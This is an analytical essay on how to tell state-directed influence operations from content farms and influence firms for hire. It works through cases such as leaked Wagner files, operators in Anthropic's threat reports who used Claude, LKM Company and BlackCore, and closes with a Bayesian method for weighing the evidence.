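The Company's files are the best public illustration of the other three tests. Wagner's founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, built this network, which is also known as Politology. Anthropic linked the scriptwriter in Bangui to it. An anonymous source sent 76 of its internal documents to the editor of *The Continent*, a pan-African newspaper, which shared them with other newsrooms. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon, Layan and Álvarez Jurado, 2026) describes 1,431 pages of strategies, accounts, staff biographies and progress reports from 2023 and 2024.

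An outside researcher found the language and layout typical of a Russian organisation, but a forger could imitate both with a chatbot. Small records that match outside sources are harder to fake in bulk. For example, *Sixty Russian agents identified* (Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado, 2026) reports that dozens of taxi receipts mention an address in St Petersburg where one of the network's managers had registered a company.

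**Tasking and reporting.** In a state campaign, we would expect someone outside the team to set the themes, approve the work or receive reports on it. Farm managers also give orders and ask for reports, so it matters who reads the reports and what the reports measure. Farm managers care about views and revenue. The Company wrote monthly work plans and lists of "key results" that recorded political effects. In Namibia it forged a letter alleging that Britain had secretly financed an opposition party. When the British High Commissioner publicly denied the story, the staff recorded the denial as proof of success, although it would have earned a farm nothing.

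The staff also exaggerated. They claimed that one campaign against South Africa's Democratic Alliance, an opponent of the long-ruling African National Congress, had reached 3.6 million people. According to *Maintaining friendly powers at all costs* (Layan and Peruchon, 2026), outside analysts found only 214 posts for another of the network's campaigns there, "DA Racists". The staff's reports are therefore good evidence of what they thought their superiors wanted, but not of what they achieved.

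Who gave the orders is less clear from the files. In a strategy paper that probably dates from August 2023, the Company assigned tasks to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The Company wanted information about French and American military plans in the Sahel, and help placing an agent in the leadership of the UN mission in the Central African Republic. This shows close cooperation, but it reads more like a request to a partner than an order from a superior. The reporters concluded from other documents and European security sources that the SVR took control at the end of 2023.

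Reporters had similar trouble with leaked files from another Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency. VSquare noted that many had no clear author, so reporters could not always tell whether a document came from the agency or the presidential administration. AI adds to the problem, because one person can now generate the plans and organisation charts of a large office in an afternoon. Leaked documents deserve more weight when an outside event confirms them, as the High Commissioner's denial did.

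A content farm's income depends on the size of its audience. The Company spent about $7.3 million in the first ten months of 2024 (the reporters' summary gives the sum in euros), and each month it received almost its entire planned budget in cash. This steady funding is strong evidence of a sponsor, but Peruchon and colleagues conceded that the use of cash made a financial link to the SVR harder to establish.

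Six days later, Layan and colleagues published another document, a questionnaire for a meeting in December 2023. In it, someone affiliated with the SVR asked how the Company would spend bank transfers so that they looked normal to Russian regulators. The Company asked for a contact in the service to help it open an account. Five days after the meeting, Intertechtrade, whose director may not exist, signed a contract with JSC Inter, which the Company used to receive money.

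The firms' accounts support this story for only a small part of the money. All Eyes on Wagner's *Anatomy of deception* (2026) reports that JSC Inter had a turnover of 6.7 million roubles in 2024 and that Intertechtrade recorded a loss of the same amount. The match suggests that money passed from one to the other. But the Company's budget for ten months was about 660 million roubles, so this route would account for roughly 1 per cent of it. Nobody has publicly traced the cash that made up the rest. Together, the questionnaire and the reporters' confidential sources are better evidence of SVR funding than the accounts.

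People at the end of the payment chain may not know who is paying them. The Company's accounts list nearly a dozen South African influencers at an average of $150 per post. One of them confirmed the rate to Layan and Peruchon but denied working for Russian agents, and thought such agents would have used a local intermediary. In Ivory Coast, a journalist who had published 18 of the Company's articles said he did not know where they came from. Payment can therefore show that a state network bought a post, but not that the publisher knowingly served the network or did anything else for it.

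AI can reduce the payments an analyst might trace, but only for some kinds of work. In August 2024 the Company paid $340,000 to place 516 articles, posts and videos, an average of $659 each. It was paying for space in real outlets and access to other people's followers, which a chatbot cannot supply.

A state campaign is likely to employ officials or contractors who answer to them, while a farm is likely to employ people from marketing or online business. Reporters identified more than 60 of the Company's agents and two SVR officers who oversaw them, including a general, Dmitry Faddeev. But most of the agents seem to have been freelancers without standard contracts, so an analyst who searched only for government employees would have missed them.

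The opposite mistake is to treat an employee's conduct as the employer's policy. In 2020 Facebook linked accounts active in Africa to people associated with the French military, but there was no evidence of direct institutional involvement by the French government or military, according to NDTV's *Facebook removes French, Russia accounts active in Africa covert disinformation campaign*. AI also makes this test harder to apply because operations that use it need fewer people, which leaves fewer careers to examine.

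### What decided Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's report contains unusually good evidence on tasks and staff. In the Central African case, the operator coordinated with the Russian state outlets RT, Sputnik Afrique and TASS. The staff contracts that Claude drafted required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", a term that a business funded by advertising would have little reason to include. The operator also had Claude score the journalists' articles and recommend whom to keep or dismiss.

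All this pointed to a pro-Russian employer, but not necessarily to the Russian state. The link to the state came from the operator's identity, which tied the work to Politology and so to the SVR. The Company's leaked files add evidence of payment. They include a budget of nearly $100,000 for May 2024, part of which went to running the same radio station, Lengo Songo. The two sources are not fully independent, because All Eyes on Wagner helped investigate the leak and also gave Anthropic the tip that started its inquiry. But a chatbot's records and a leaked budget are different kinds of evidence, so both are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

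In the Iranian case, the users' employers pointed to state direction. Anthropic removed three accounts and tied each to an institution: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which belongs to the culture ministry, the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi province, and the Bina Cultural Observatory. The users hid their locations from Anthropic's systems but repeatedly mentioned their workplaces and jobs in conversation. One described the role of Iran's cultural attachés as "not to be the narrator, but the director" of the stories they spread.

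Anyone can claim a job in a chat or paste a ministry's logo into a document, so Anthropic checked the people involved against public sources. In one case it also used account data to link the activity to a director-level official at the observatory. The tasks also fitted the claimed employers. One account produced plans for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader, which a content farm would have struggled to sell. Anthropic calls these operations "state-aligned", but they meet the definition of state-directed used here because the people involved were working within or on behalf of a state institution, on its programme. Evidence of a separate payment was unnecessary, since a salary would cover the work.

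The most important published evidence in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) case identified the intended recipients of the work. A standing instruction file named senior UAE officials, and the operator prepared several documents for direct delivery to them. The operator also funded a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts and wrote speeches for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. The instructions ruled out any mention of the UAE. A government has reason to want speeches that conceal whose interests they serve, but a content farm would earn no income from them.

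Anthropic linked the operation to UAE officials with high confidence. The published evidence is weaker than in the Iranian case, because a consultant hoping for a contract might also name officials as recipients, and Anthropic does not say how it ruled this out. Its report is also inconsistent about the result. The overview lists testimony delivered in a live UN session, but the case study says Anthropic could not confirm whether any of it reached its audience.

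The Russian state-media case depended on matching Claude's output to what state outlets ran. One post on Sputnik Africa's X account was identical to text Claude had written, and at least one script went on air. The four users included a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a contractor working under a presenter from Sputnik's Spanish service, and an employee of a state-owned outlet. The editor's old job alone would have been a weak tie, but his articles were still appearing on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the state news agency RIA Novosti. This is good evidence that state outlets used the copy and supervised some of the people who produced it, but it does not establish that the Kremlin chose the stories.

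Anthropic found nothing comparable in Bangladesh. On content alone, the operation looked more like a state influence campaign than a content farm, since its 300 or so false stories consistently favoured the Awami League. But the operator's notes were about the audience. The stories were to be "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers to follow. Anthropic reported no official who was due to receive the work, no one who approved it, and no employer or payment.

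That absence is only moderate evidence. A person working alone has less reason to write progress reports than an employee, and a party or foreign agency could have given instructions by telephone and paid in cash, which Anthropic would not have seen. Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence of state direction or funding is therefore more accurate than a statement that there was none.

Signs of organisation do not always indicate a state either. Anthropic found an operation linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement that wants to overthrow the government. A committee approved content, and the users kept referring to "our contract". At least four of the users worked for the official media of the movement's political wing. These findings suggest that the movement directed the operation.

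### When state media repeat a story

State media take much of their daily material from other people. The former Sputnik Moldova editor fed Claude Romanian and Moldovan news, polling data and social media posts by opposition politicians. Russian outlets picked up complaints that the politicians had already posted, but a reader who later saw one on RIA Novosti might have thought that Moscow had invented it and given it to the politician.

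Most of the stories a state broadcaster repeats may be independent, even if it is far more likely to repeat a story it planted. Suppose that 1,000 independent stories in a month would suit the broadcaster, and that it repeats 2 per cent of them, or 20. Suppose it also plants five stories and repeats all five. It is then 50 times as likely to repeat a planted story as an independent one, yet 20 of the 25 stories it repeats, or 80 per cent, are independent. These numbers are invented, but there will usually be far more independent stories to choose from than planted ones.

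Commercial sites also copy state media. A Malaysian site in Anthropic's report, for example, reprinted Russian and Chinese state media for a commercial operator. If a page and a state outlet carry the same story, the earliest known version is a good starting point for working out who copied whom, although both may have taken it from a third source.

Anthropic found that the Russian desks planted stories by passing claims through chains of outlets to make them look independently confirmed. To show that a state planted a particular story, an analyst needs evidence that it was involved before the story appeared, such as a draft, an instruction or a payment. Repetition afterwards is not enough, because a state may repeat a story it likes but had no part in.

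### CSS Engineering

In July 2024 DFRLab investigated a supposed Cameroonian broadcaster, Ebene Media TV, which had more than 400,000 subscribers on YouTube. DFRLab's *Fake Cameroonian news sites spread pro-Russia, anti-France content* traced it to CSS Engineering, a Cameroonian company whose chief executive named himself as the owner on Facebook. DFRLab collected 37,918 articles from the broadcaster's website. About 9,200 of them covered France, 7,300 Russia and 6,200 Ukraine, while only 171 covered Cameroon.

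A Cameroonian outlet that covers Cameroon so little looks suspicious. Almost 4,000 of the articles contained the web address of RT's French service or Sputnik. But many others came from the football site Footmercato and the French edition of *Slate*. Sister channels used the same AI voices for sport and for advice on emigrating to Canada. CSS Engineering owned at least 23 news domains between 2018 and 2020. Early Ebene videos asked for donations through PayPal.

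These practices are typical of a content farm. The focus on France and Russia could reflect a client's wishes, but a French-speaking audience outside Cameroon would also explain it. Facebook posting peaked in August 2023, after the coup in Niger, when either a propagandist or a content farm would have posted more. DFRLab did not report that a state directed or paid CSS Engineering, so the company is best described as a state-aligned business that profited from disinformation. Any contracts that came to light might change that description.

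### African pages for French voters

The evidence is more evenly balanced for a group of Facebook pages aimed at France before its 2024 elections. *From Africa with a Russian Agenda* (Nazari, 2024) examines six pages posing as communities of French patriots, Muslims or members of the African diaspora. The administrators whose locations Facebook disclosed were in Benin, Burkina Faso and Mali. The pages' 128 advertisements reached at least 1.9 million users in France. Meta later removed 19 pages, which had apparently run more than 500 advertisements and reached 8 million users.

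The pages backed opposing camps, as a content farm serving several audiences might. Pages aimed at patriots promoted the far-right National Rally, while the diaspora page supported the left-wing party La France Insoumise. But the advertisements for every audience were hostile to Macron and opposed French support for Ukraine. These shared themes are easier to explain if a client supplied them than if a farm tested separately what each audience likes.

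In 2022, one related page promoted Macron's policies, including the reception of Ukrainian refugees. It stopped posting that June, resumed a year later with attacks on him, and in February 2024 changed its name and began praising Russia's allies in Africa. A Senegalese publication had linked the page to a social media agency that ran pro-Macron pages in 2022. Nazari confirmed some details of the publication's report but not the agency's role in the later pages. The agency may have changed clients, or the page may have changed owners. Either would fit this history well.

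DFRLab's *Pro-Russian Facebook pages spread anti-French, anti-UN content in West Africa* (2024) followed 16 pages that seem to belong to the same network. The pages spent at least €2,848 on advertisements, and some paid for each other's. This spending is weak evidence of state direction, since Sri Lankan farms also bought advertisements. Reposts from RT and Sputnik are also weak evidence, for the reasons already given. A commercial motive is harder to find for the advertisements that promoted the Russian House in Bangui, a supposed cultural centre, and its head, Dmitry Sytyi.

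The network also had photographs about ten days before they appeared in a news article, so it could not have copied them from the news. Several advertisements used them to show Africans in Paris protesting against a supposed plan by Macron to send them to fight in Ukraine. DFRLab found no record of the protest, and different people held identical signs at a series of tourist sites. Someone had apparently arranged for people to pose in Paris, which suggests a budget and helpers in France. This was useful evidence in 2024, but an image generator could now produce such pictures for almost nothing.

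The pages were probably paid work for someone who wanted to promote Russian interests. Nazari could not say with certainty who was behind them, and DFRLab only suspected a connection with Wagner. Without evidence of instructions or payment from a Russian body, it would be premature to call the operation state-directed.

### Videos praising Ibrahim Traoré

Captain Ibrahim Traoré took power in Burkina Faso in a 2022 coup and moved the country closer to Russia. AI-generated videos show him defying the International Monetary Fund, and show Beyoncé and the pope praising him. New Lines Magazine's *Africa's AI Strongmen* examined TikTok accounts devoted to him and to the two rival generals in Sudan's civil war. The 100 most viewed videos together had 144 million views. Looking for one operator behind a genre this large would be a mistake.

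Some of its makers want money. Several accounts that the magazine studied sold courses on profiting from viral AI videos. Others are sincere, like the Kenyan marketer who runs a YouTube channel called The Sahel Informer and told the magazine that he was "just trying to get the message out there". eNCA's *Fake AI videos of R. Kelly, pope spread cult of Burkina junta chief*, a report from AFP, quotes a Burkinabe communications specialist who said that some makers were after money while others worked for the junta's online propaganda unit, BIR-C. Burkina Faso would be the state directing any video from that unit.

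HumAngle's *The Deepfakes Moving Africa Carry European Fingerprints* traced seven of the fake speeches to three YouTube channels and concluded that the channels were a single network run from France. The location given for two of the channels is reasonable evidence, though channel owners can misstate it. The claim of a common operator is weaker because it depends heavily on AI models that compared the wording of the videos and their descriptions. HumAngle gives no error rate for this comparison, and channels in a popular genre copy from one another. The BBC's *How influencers dey use deepfakes, celebrities and misinformation* describes how several YouTube channels retold an invented story about Traoré on an aeroplane as if it were true, although a version with 4.5 million views was labelled "work of fiction".

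HumAngle has better evidence of motive. The videos carried advertisements, which suggests that the channels made money, although YouTube also places advertisements on channels that receive no share of the revenue. Of the 112 videos on one channel, Univers Inspirant, 106 were about Traoré and six celebrated French leaders past and present. A campaign for Traoré or Russia would have little reason to publish those six, but a business looking for viewers might well try them.

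Russia had an interest in the region. Forbidden Stories' *In the Sahel, journalists, activists and NGOs in the crosshairs* reports that the Company worked to strengthen the alliance between Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger. That gives Russia a motive but does not show that Russia commissioned the videos. AFP's Burkinabe source ruled out direct Russian links to BIR-C and said that its message "suits Russia, which amplifies it in turn". Philip Obaji, a Nigerian journalist, told AFP that media in Burkina Faso and Togo had taken money from Russian-linked agents to relay the campaigns. Both could be right, since Russia may have paid to spread videos it had no part in making.

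## When the operator is a firm for hire

A firm for hire is hard to classify as either a state operation or a business because it can be both. Its staff work for money even if a ministry has approved every post, so a profit motive doesn't rule out a state client.

In 2025, Anthropic published its first case of what it calls influence-as-a-service. The operator used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X, which interacted with thousands of real accounts. Claude wrote the personas' posts and decided when each should comment, like or share. Abidi, in *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas*, reports at least four campaigns, which supported or undermined European, Iranian, Kenyan and Emirati interests. The activity resembled state-sponsored work, but Anthropic found no link to a state.

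Together, the campaigns look like the work of a company with several customers, all or none of whom could have been governments.

### From operator to client

To conclude that a government was behind a firm's campaign, an analyst has to establish four things:

1. The firm ran the assets.
2. Someone outside the firm commissioned or paid for this particular campaign.
3. That client was a particular person or organisation.
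4. The client was a government body or acted for one.

Servers, registration records and an AI company's account data can establish the first point, and investigations usually stop there. Anne-Sophie Dhiver, deputy head of VIGINUM, told Pédech in *Ingérences numériques étrangères* (2026) that her agency's open-source methods could not identify a possible client in a recent French case.

A firm that sells influence may run a campaign that no client paid for, though people tend to assume otherwise. It may do so at its own expense to impress a prospective customer, as the Chinese contractor behind the data-centre posts may have done. The firm may also be testing its software, or the campaign may reflect its owner's political views.

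Identifying the client is harder still, because the parties often avoid putting anything in writing. *Changing the course of elections is the primary mission of influence agencies* (Peruchon, 2023) draws on an interview with a former project manager at a communications agency, identified by the pseudonym Edouard. He said his agency often worked without contracts and that some of its services could not appear in a written report. In Africa, its clients were mostly governments, presidencies and ministries. He put the biggest contracts at €20,000 to €50,000 a month, usually for renewable six-month periods, and said that no country kept the same agency for more than three years.

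At those rates a six-month job is worth €120,000 to €300,000. Someone studying websites would not see that payment, though a bank would notice it. If Edouard is right about how often countries change agencies, proof that a firm worked for a government in one year is poor evidence of who its clients are a few years later. He is a single anonymous source, though Peruchon found that his prices matched the market.

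The fourth point depends on what counts as the state. A minister can pay for posts from a ministry's budget or from campaign funds, and a friendly businessman can pay without telling the minister. The client may also be a political party. A domestic party reportedly funded a TikTok campaign in Romania, though the case is disputed.

Each step adds doubt. Suppose an analyst is 95 per cent sure that a firm ran the assets. If it did, there is a 90 per cent chance that someone paid for the campaign. If someone paid, there is a 60 per cent chance that it was a certain consultancy, and if it was, a 70 per cent chance that the consultancy was acting for a ministry. The probability that all four are true is

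0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.36

The analyst thinks each step is more likely than not, but should still judge that the ministry probably did not order the campaign through this consultancy.

Internal documents can settle several steps at once, as the leaked files did for the Company, Wagner's former influence branch. But investigators can't count on getting them. *Breached* (2026), by INPACT, the group that runs All Eyes on Wagner, draws on a newer hack and reports that Russia has taken drastic measures to secure its influence operations.

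### LKM Company and the Congo articles

The evidence against LKM Company, the French advertising agency, is strong on the first point and thin on the rest. About 70 supposedly local news sites ran on shared hosting behind a single deployment, which allowed Anthropic to connect them to one operator account. The operator registered their domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. Each site had invented journalists and a matching X account. More than 250 fake commenters, most created in June and July 2025, promoted the articles.

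The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, focusing particularly on the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Claude wrote some from scratch and produced others by rewriting real journalists' work. It sometimes gave one story opposite slants for different audiences, or added politics to apolitical stories. Anthropic concluded that the slant depended on who was paying at the time.

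That goes somewhat further than the published evidence. Anthropic cites no invoice or contract, and a content farm that wanted readers on both sides would also publish opposite slants. Each article aimed to raise the site's search ranking and contained three or four links to other pages on the same site. Edouard described a related practice, in which agencies use links from networks of small sites to push a client's page up Google's results. LKM may have been selling search rankings as well as opinions, or building up the sites before it had found customers for them. Still, the operator was an advertising agency and most of the articles attracted few real readers, so it is more likely than not that someone paid for at least part of the work.

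The coverage of Congo is the best clue to a customer. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the country's conflict with Rwanda within three minutes, adjusting the tone for each region. The network published 318 articles on Congo, which typically supported the Congolese government's position, especially on mineral deals and Rwanda.

The 318 articles on Congo are only 3.6 per cent of the total across the network's 70 sites. The network had a news page devoted to Congo, and the conflict was major news that year, so even a publisher with no customer there might have published a similar number.

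The slant and placement of the articles are better evidence. The network took both sides elsewhere but kept mostly to one side on Congo. It also adapted the same story for readers in regions where few people follow Congolese politics. A publisher looking for clicks would have little reason to do this, but it would serve a customer who wanted a position to appear in many countries at once. The three-minute interval suggests that one system published the articles, which the shared hosting had already indicated, but it is not evidence about the customer.

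The Congo articles therefore make it more likely that someone paid for the coverage, but they barely narrow down who. The government in Kinshasa, its political allies, a mining company with a contract to protect, or a lobbyist working for any of them would have liked the articles, and all would have wanted much the same text.

The network's followers don't show who commissioned it either, because anyone can follow a public account. In the first weeks, most of the fake personas that followed its X accounts had ties to Congo, and an account calling itself a Congolese civilian "digital army" also followed several of those accounts. Anthropic thought the work might reflect the interests of customers with a stake in the conflict, but it could not confirm who had commissioned the work and found no evidence that any government had directed it.

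### BBS Bilisim and the Malaysian prime minister

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold access to a complete platform for manipulating elections. In its documents, the company called the platform a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem", although it presented the platform as a defence against disinformation. The company used Claude to build a system that combined census data with millions of voter records. The system targeted voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies on race, religion and royalty. The platform also managed about 1,000 fake X accounts, and its operators fabricated intelligence dossiers about an opposition politician and civil-society groups.

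The sitting prime minister stood to benefit, and one request was for a million artificial views on his account. He or his government may have been the client, but a party official or a wealthy supporter could also have ordered the views. Or the company might have boosted his figures to demonstrate its product while trying to win government work. It was pursuing a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that it got one.

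The platform's dashboards recorded millions of likes and views for a senior government official's account. Those figures come from the seller's own software, and Anthropic could not verify them.

The platform also ran a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, which republished articles from the Chinese state outlets Xinhua and CGTN, Russia's Sputnik and RIA, and TV BRICS without crediting them. Hiding these sources doesn't by itself point to Moscow or Beijing, because the site also hid its use of Malaysian journalism. It had Claude rewrite local reports several times before publishing them under invented bylines. A site that pretends to do its own reporting has to hide all its sources, whether or not they are tied to a state.

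State media are also a convenient source of foreign news for commercial sites. Suppose the odds that Russia or China was the client were 1 to 20 before anyone noticed the reprints. Suppose also that a site working for either country has a 90 per cent chance of reprinting such articles, and a commercial site has a 30 per cent chance. The reprints are then three times as likely if the client is Russia or China, so the odds rise to 3 to 20, a probability of about 13 per cent. The inputs are guesses, but the reprints are weak evidence unless commercial sites rarely copy state media.

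The rest of the platform is better evidence of what a client wanted. The voter profiles, dossiers and artificial views all concerned Malaysian domestic politics. Anthropic reports no instruction that served Russia or China, though a foreign government might also care about Malaysian politics.

### One template for a minister and for shops

Much of this trade is far smaller. Cornelissen, Findlay and Scholtz (2026) describe networks of paid influencers who manufacture political sentiment, and call this influence for hire a defining feature of African electoral politics. They attribute the market to economic necessity and report that domestic and foreign actors exploit it.

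The Kenyan operator who had Claude write batches of 50 tweets seems to work for hire. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 general election. The operator also used the same template under the name "Elkins Marketer" to promote retail brands, with a link in every fifth post.

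The operator used the same template for a minister and a shop, so they are probably a marketer, and marketers usually have customers. But the template does not establish that anyone paid for the political tweets, which the operator could have written out of conviction or in the hope of being hired. Anthropic noted that Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers for such work, which makes a paying client more likely but does not identify one.

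Anthropic found the campaign plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition but saw no evidence of government involvement. Both can be true, because ministers are also party politicians. The campaign would be state-directed if a ministry had ordered the tweets, but deceptive domestic campaigning if a party or a private supporter had ordered them.

### BlackCore in France and Angola

Researchers have identified a government client of BlackCore, an Israeli influence company, but they have not found out who, if anyone, hired it to interfere in the French municipal elections of 15 and 22 March 2026.

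The French campaign targeted three mayoral candidates from La France Insoumise, a left-wing party that supports the Palestinian cause. A fake blog accused Sébastien Delogu, the candidate in Marseille, of rape, and leaflets posted in the city carried a code linking to it. Other sites and pages attacked François Piquemal in Toulouse and David Guiraud in Roubaix. One site posed as a guide for Muslim voters and listed 108 left-wing candidates, while a fake Catholic nationalist movement warned people about the site. The online material reached few people.

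VIGINUM's technical report on the operation, which it named Rokh Solis, starts with the sites. Four of them appeared between 9 and 19 February and shared technical features. Images on three had the same author name in their metadata. Some file names on the fake voters' guide contained Hebrew characters, and a TikTok account that promoted the campaign had a location in Israel.

The fake accounts linked the French campaign to Angola. Two of them had liked posts by members of a separate group of 48 accounts that promoted the Angolan government and its ruling party, the MPLA. Some accounts in that group had commented on Angolan government posts in French instead of Portuguese. BlackCore's website had a page about training the Angolan government in February 2026. On another page, BlackCore claimed to have 1,600 fake accounts and described infiltrating Facebook groups, as the accounts in the French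 campaign had done.

This evidence makes BlackCore a likely operator, but even the first of the four points is not fully settled. VIGINUM called an Israeli company "probably" responsible, but wrote that it could not determine the company's identity and exact role with enough confidence. BlackCore's infrastructure overlapped with that of several other companies. For example, a login page for managing fake accounts named Galacticos AI as the developer, but a tool's developer may have no part in how others use it. BlackCore also seems to be missing from Israel's company register, so the name may be a brand that several businesses share.

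A former head of Israel's national cyber directorate runs an incubator that supports Galacticos AI. This shows that a former official has a commercial interest in one of the companies, but it is far from showing that the Israeli government ordered a campaign in Toulouse.

VIGINUM linked the same operation to other votes. It found that at least 256 fake accounts posted 1,400 comments between January and May 2026, mostly under posts by Scotland's first minister, John Swinney, his party and his office. It had less evidence for New York's 2025 mayoral election, where a few accounts joined local Facebook groups in October, and two shared posts by Andrew Cuomo, who was running against Zohran Mamdani.

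The evidence about a client is much stronger for Angola. The Citizen Lab's *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) describes a training programme that BlackCore gave to Angolan government employees, which included launching a supervised influence operation. Stargardter and Satter (2026) had already seen documents in which BlackCore claimed credit for a 14-week operation for an African government, starting that January (*France probes whether Israeli firm BlackCore interfered in local elections, sources say*). They did not name the government, but the dates fit Angola.

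A firm's account of its own success is partly advertising, so the documents need support from other sources. Meta provided some when it told Stargardter and Satter that the network behind the African operation was tied to the French campaign, and that it had removed a network that originated in Israel and "primarily targeted France". Meta did not say who was responsible. Together with the training programme, this is good evidence that BlackCore worked for a government in Africa. The Angolan operation probably counts as state-directed, since government employees helped to launch it.

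But Angola's government has no obvious interest in who becomes mayor of Toulouse. The overlap between the accounts suggests that the same operator ran both campaigns. A firm has good reason to reuse its accounts for different customers, so the overlap doesn't show that the campaigns had the same client.

The choice of targets suggests another kind of client. La France Insoumise, Swinney and Mamdani had all criticised Israel or supported the Palestinians. Some of the fake X accounts that followed the blog about Delogu had otherwise reposted only French material from ELNET, a pro-Israel organisation, and an initiative it had launched. VIGINUM treated this as a sign of foreign involvement but did not say that ELNET had commissioned the campaign or known about it. A client who wanted to defend Israel's standing might have chosen these targets, but so might an operator acting out of conviction,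 without a client. According to L'Orient Today's *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes* (2026), VIGINUM's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, said its investigations had not identified the sponsors, "if indeed they exist".

VIGINUM classified the campaign as "foreign digital interference", which means the actor must be foreign but need not be a state. Dhiver told Pédech that foreigners who spread sensational political content purely for advertising money often meet all the criteria too.

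Some of the people affected went further than VIGINUM, which had established neither a connection with Benjamin Netanyahu nor a state client. The Assemblée nationale's *Ingérences étrangères lors des élections municipales* records that Piquemal asked the prime minister whether people close to Netanyahu were now deciding some French elections. Swinney responded to the findings about Scotland by calling for more action against "hostile state online interference". Israel's foreign ministry said it was not aware of BlackCore, and its embassy in Paris denied any intention to interfere. Official denials are weak evidence, but nothing published so far contradicts these.

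BlackCore has not answered the allegations. It did not reply to messages that Stargardter and Satter sent through its website and LinkedIn page, both of which then went offline. In June it had still not responded to repeated requests, L'Orient Today reported. A guilty company might behave this way, but so might any company that promises its clients discretion.

French intelligence agencies are trying to find out who commissioned the campaign. In May, Paris prosecutors opened an inquiry into whether a foreign state had targeted the candidates, as Stargardter reported in *Paris prosecutors probe alleged foreign smear campaigns in local elections* (2026). The operator paid a press-release service to place an article about the fake voters' guide on legitimate websites, and Piquemal says that disparaging advertisements about him ran in the newspaper *La Dépêche du Midi*. Both businesses should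 have records of who paid them, and those records would probably lead to the operator. To find a client, the prosecutors would need to know who paid the operator, which may require the help that the French government has requested from Israel.

### Naming the operator and leaving the client open

A report on a firm for hire should describe the operator, the payment and the client in separate sentences, each with its own degree of confidence. Otherwise readers may mistake strong evidence about servers for evidence about payment. The report can mention who stood to benefit if it makes clear that benefiting is not the same as paying. In a headline about LKM, "French agency ran fake news sites" would be accurate, but "Congo-linked network" would imply a client that nobody has identified.

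For LKM, the wording could be:

> LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, operated about 70 fake news sites (high confidence). It probably produced some of the articles for paying customers (moderate confidence), whose identities are unknown. Articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo mostly supported its government. There is no evidence that the government, or anyone acting for it, commissioned or paid for them. Contracts, invoices or bank records could change this assessment.

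The French campaign needs more cautious wording about the operator:

BlackCore, an Israeli influence company, probably ran the campaign in France, perhaps with other companies that share its infrastructure. Investigators have not established whether anyone commissioned it. BlackCore has trained government employees in Angola, but that does not show who, if anyone, paid for the French campaign. BlackCore did not respond to requests for comment.

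## Weighing the evidence and stating confidence

An investigation usually ends with several findings that each fit more than one explanation. For example, a network that repeats a government's positions and carries no advertising could be working for that government, working for a political party, or making money in a way that nobody has spotted. The analyst has to combine such findings into one judgement and make clear how confident they are in it.

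### Bayes' rule with three explanations

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation after a new finding. The analyst starts with a probability for each explanation, called its prior. Each prior is then multiplied by a likelihood, the chance of seeing the finding if that explanation is true. Dividing each product by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 100 per cent:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / total of P(H) × P(E given H) across all explanations

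H is an explanation and E is the finding. The odds formula for shared advertising identifiers is the same rule applied to two explanations.

Suppose an analyst considers three explanations for a group of political pages: a state directs the operator, a private client hired the operator, or the operator runs a content farm for their own advertising profit. The explanations must not overlap, so a farm that also takes orders from a ministry counts as state-directed. All the numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. The priors are 15 per cent for a state, 15 per cent for a private client and 70 per cent for a farm.

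The analyst finds that the pages echo a government. The estimated chance of seeing this is 90 per cent if the operator is state-directed, 50 per cent if it has a private client and 45 per cent if it is a farm. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities of 15, 15 and 70 per cent gives 0.135, 0.075 and 0.315. Dividing each by their total, 0.525, gives about 26, 14 and 60 per cent. A farm is still the best explanation, because farms were common to begin with and almost half of them would echo the government too.

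The analyst then looks for income from advertising, donations or sales and finds none. The chance of finding none is 80 per cent if the operation works for either kind of client, but 10 per cent if it is a content farm.

| Explanation | Prior | After the echo | After finding no income |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-directed | 15% | 26% | 54% |
| Hired by a private client | 15% | 14% | 30% |
| Own advertising profit | 70% | 60% | 16% |

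State direction is now the leading explanation, but only because the analyst found no income, which makes a content farm less likely. That finding doesn't help distinguish a state from a private client, so state direction is still 1.8 times as likely as a private client, the same as before the analyst looked for income. Only evidence about tasks, payments or staff could distinguish the two.

Cheap AI content may change these results. If 80 per cent of farms echoed a government, the echo would be almost worthless as evidence, raising the probability of state direction only from 15 to 18 per cent. AI may also weaken the income test. If 30 per cent of farms showed no income and 80 per cent echoed a government, the same two findings as before would now make a farm the most likely explanation, at 50 per cent, followed by state direction at 32 per cent and a private client at 18 per cent.

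### Where the priors come from

An analyst who gave the three explanations equal priors would put the probability of state direction at 49 per cent after the echo alone, instead of 26 per cent. Priors should reflect base rates, meaning how often each explanation turns out to be true among cases that reach the analyst in the same way.

In its figures for 2025, the EEAS attributed 29 per cent of the 540 incidents it detected to Russia and 6 per cent to China, and left 65 per cent unattributed. The combined 35 per cent is the share of incidents it attributed to those two states, and is not a base rate for how likely a suspicious network is to be working for a state.

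But the EEAS sample includes only activity that public reporting or independent analysis had linked to foreign manipulation. A page that posts about a minister purely for advertising money would probably never enter it. The figures have no category for such businesses, so if the analyst drops the unattributed incidents, only state activity remains. The analyst can't treat the unattributed incidents as commercial either, because they show signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese assets.

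The EEAS also counts incidents, while the analyst wants to know about operators, and one busy operation can cause dozens of incidents. In addition, 88 per cent of the material was on X, partly because researchers can get data from X more easily. The figures would therefore be a poor guide to Facebook pages even if the sample had no other problems.

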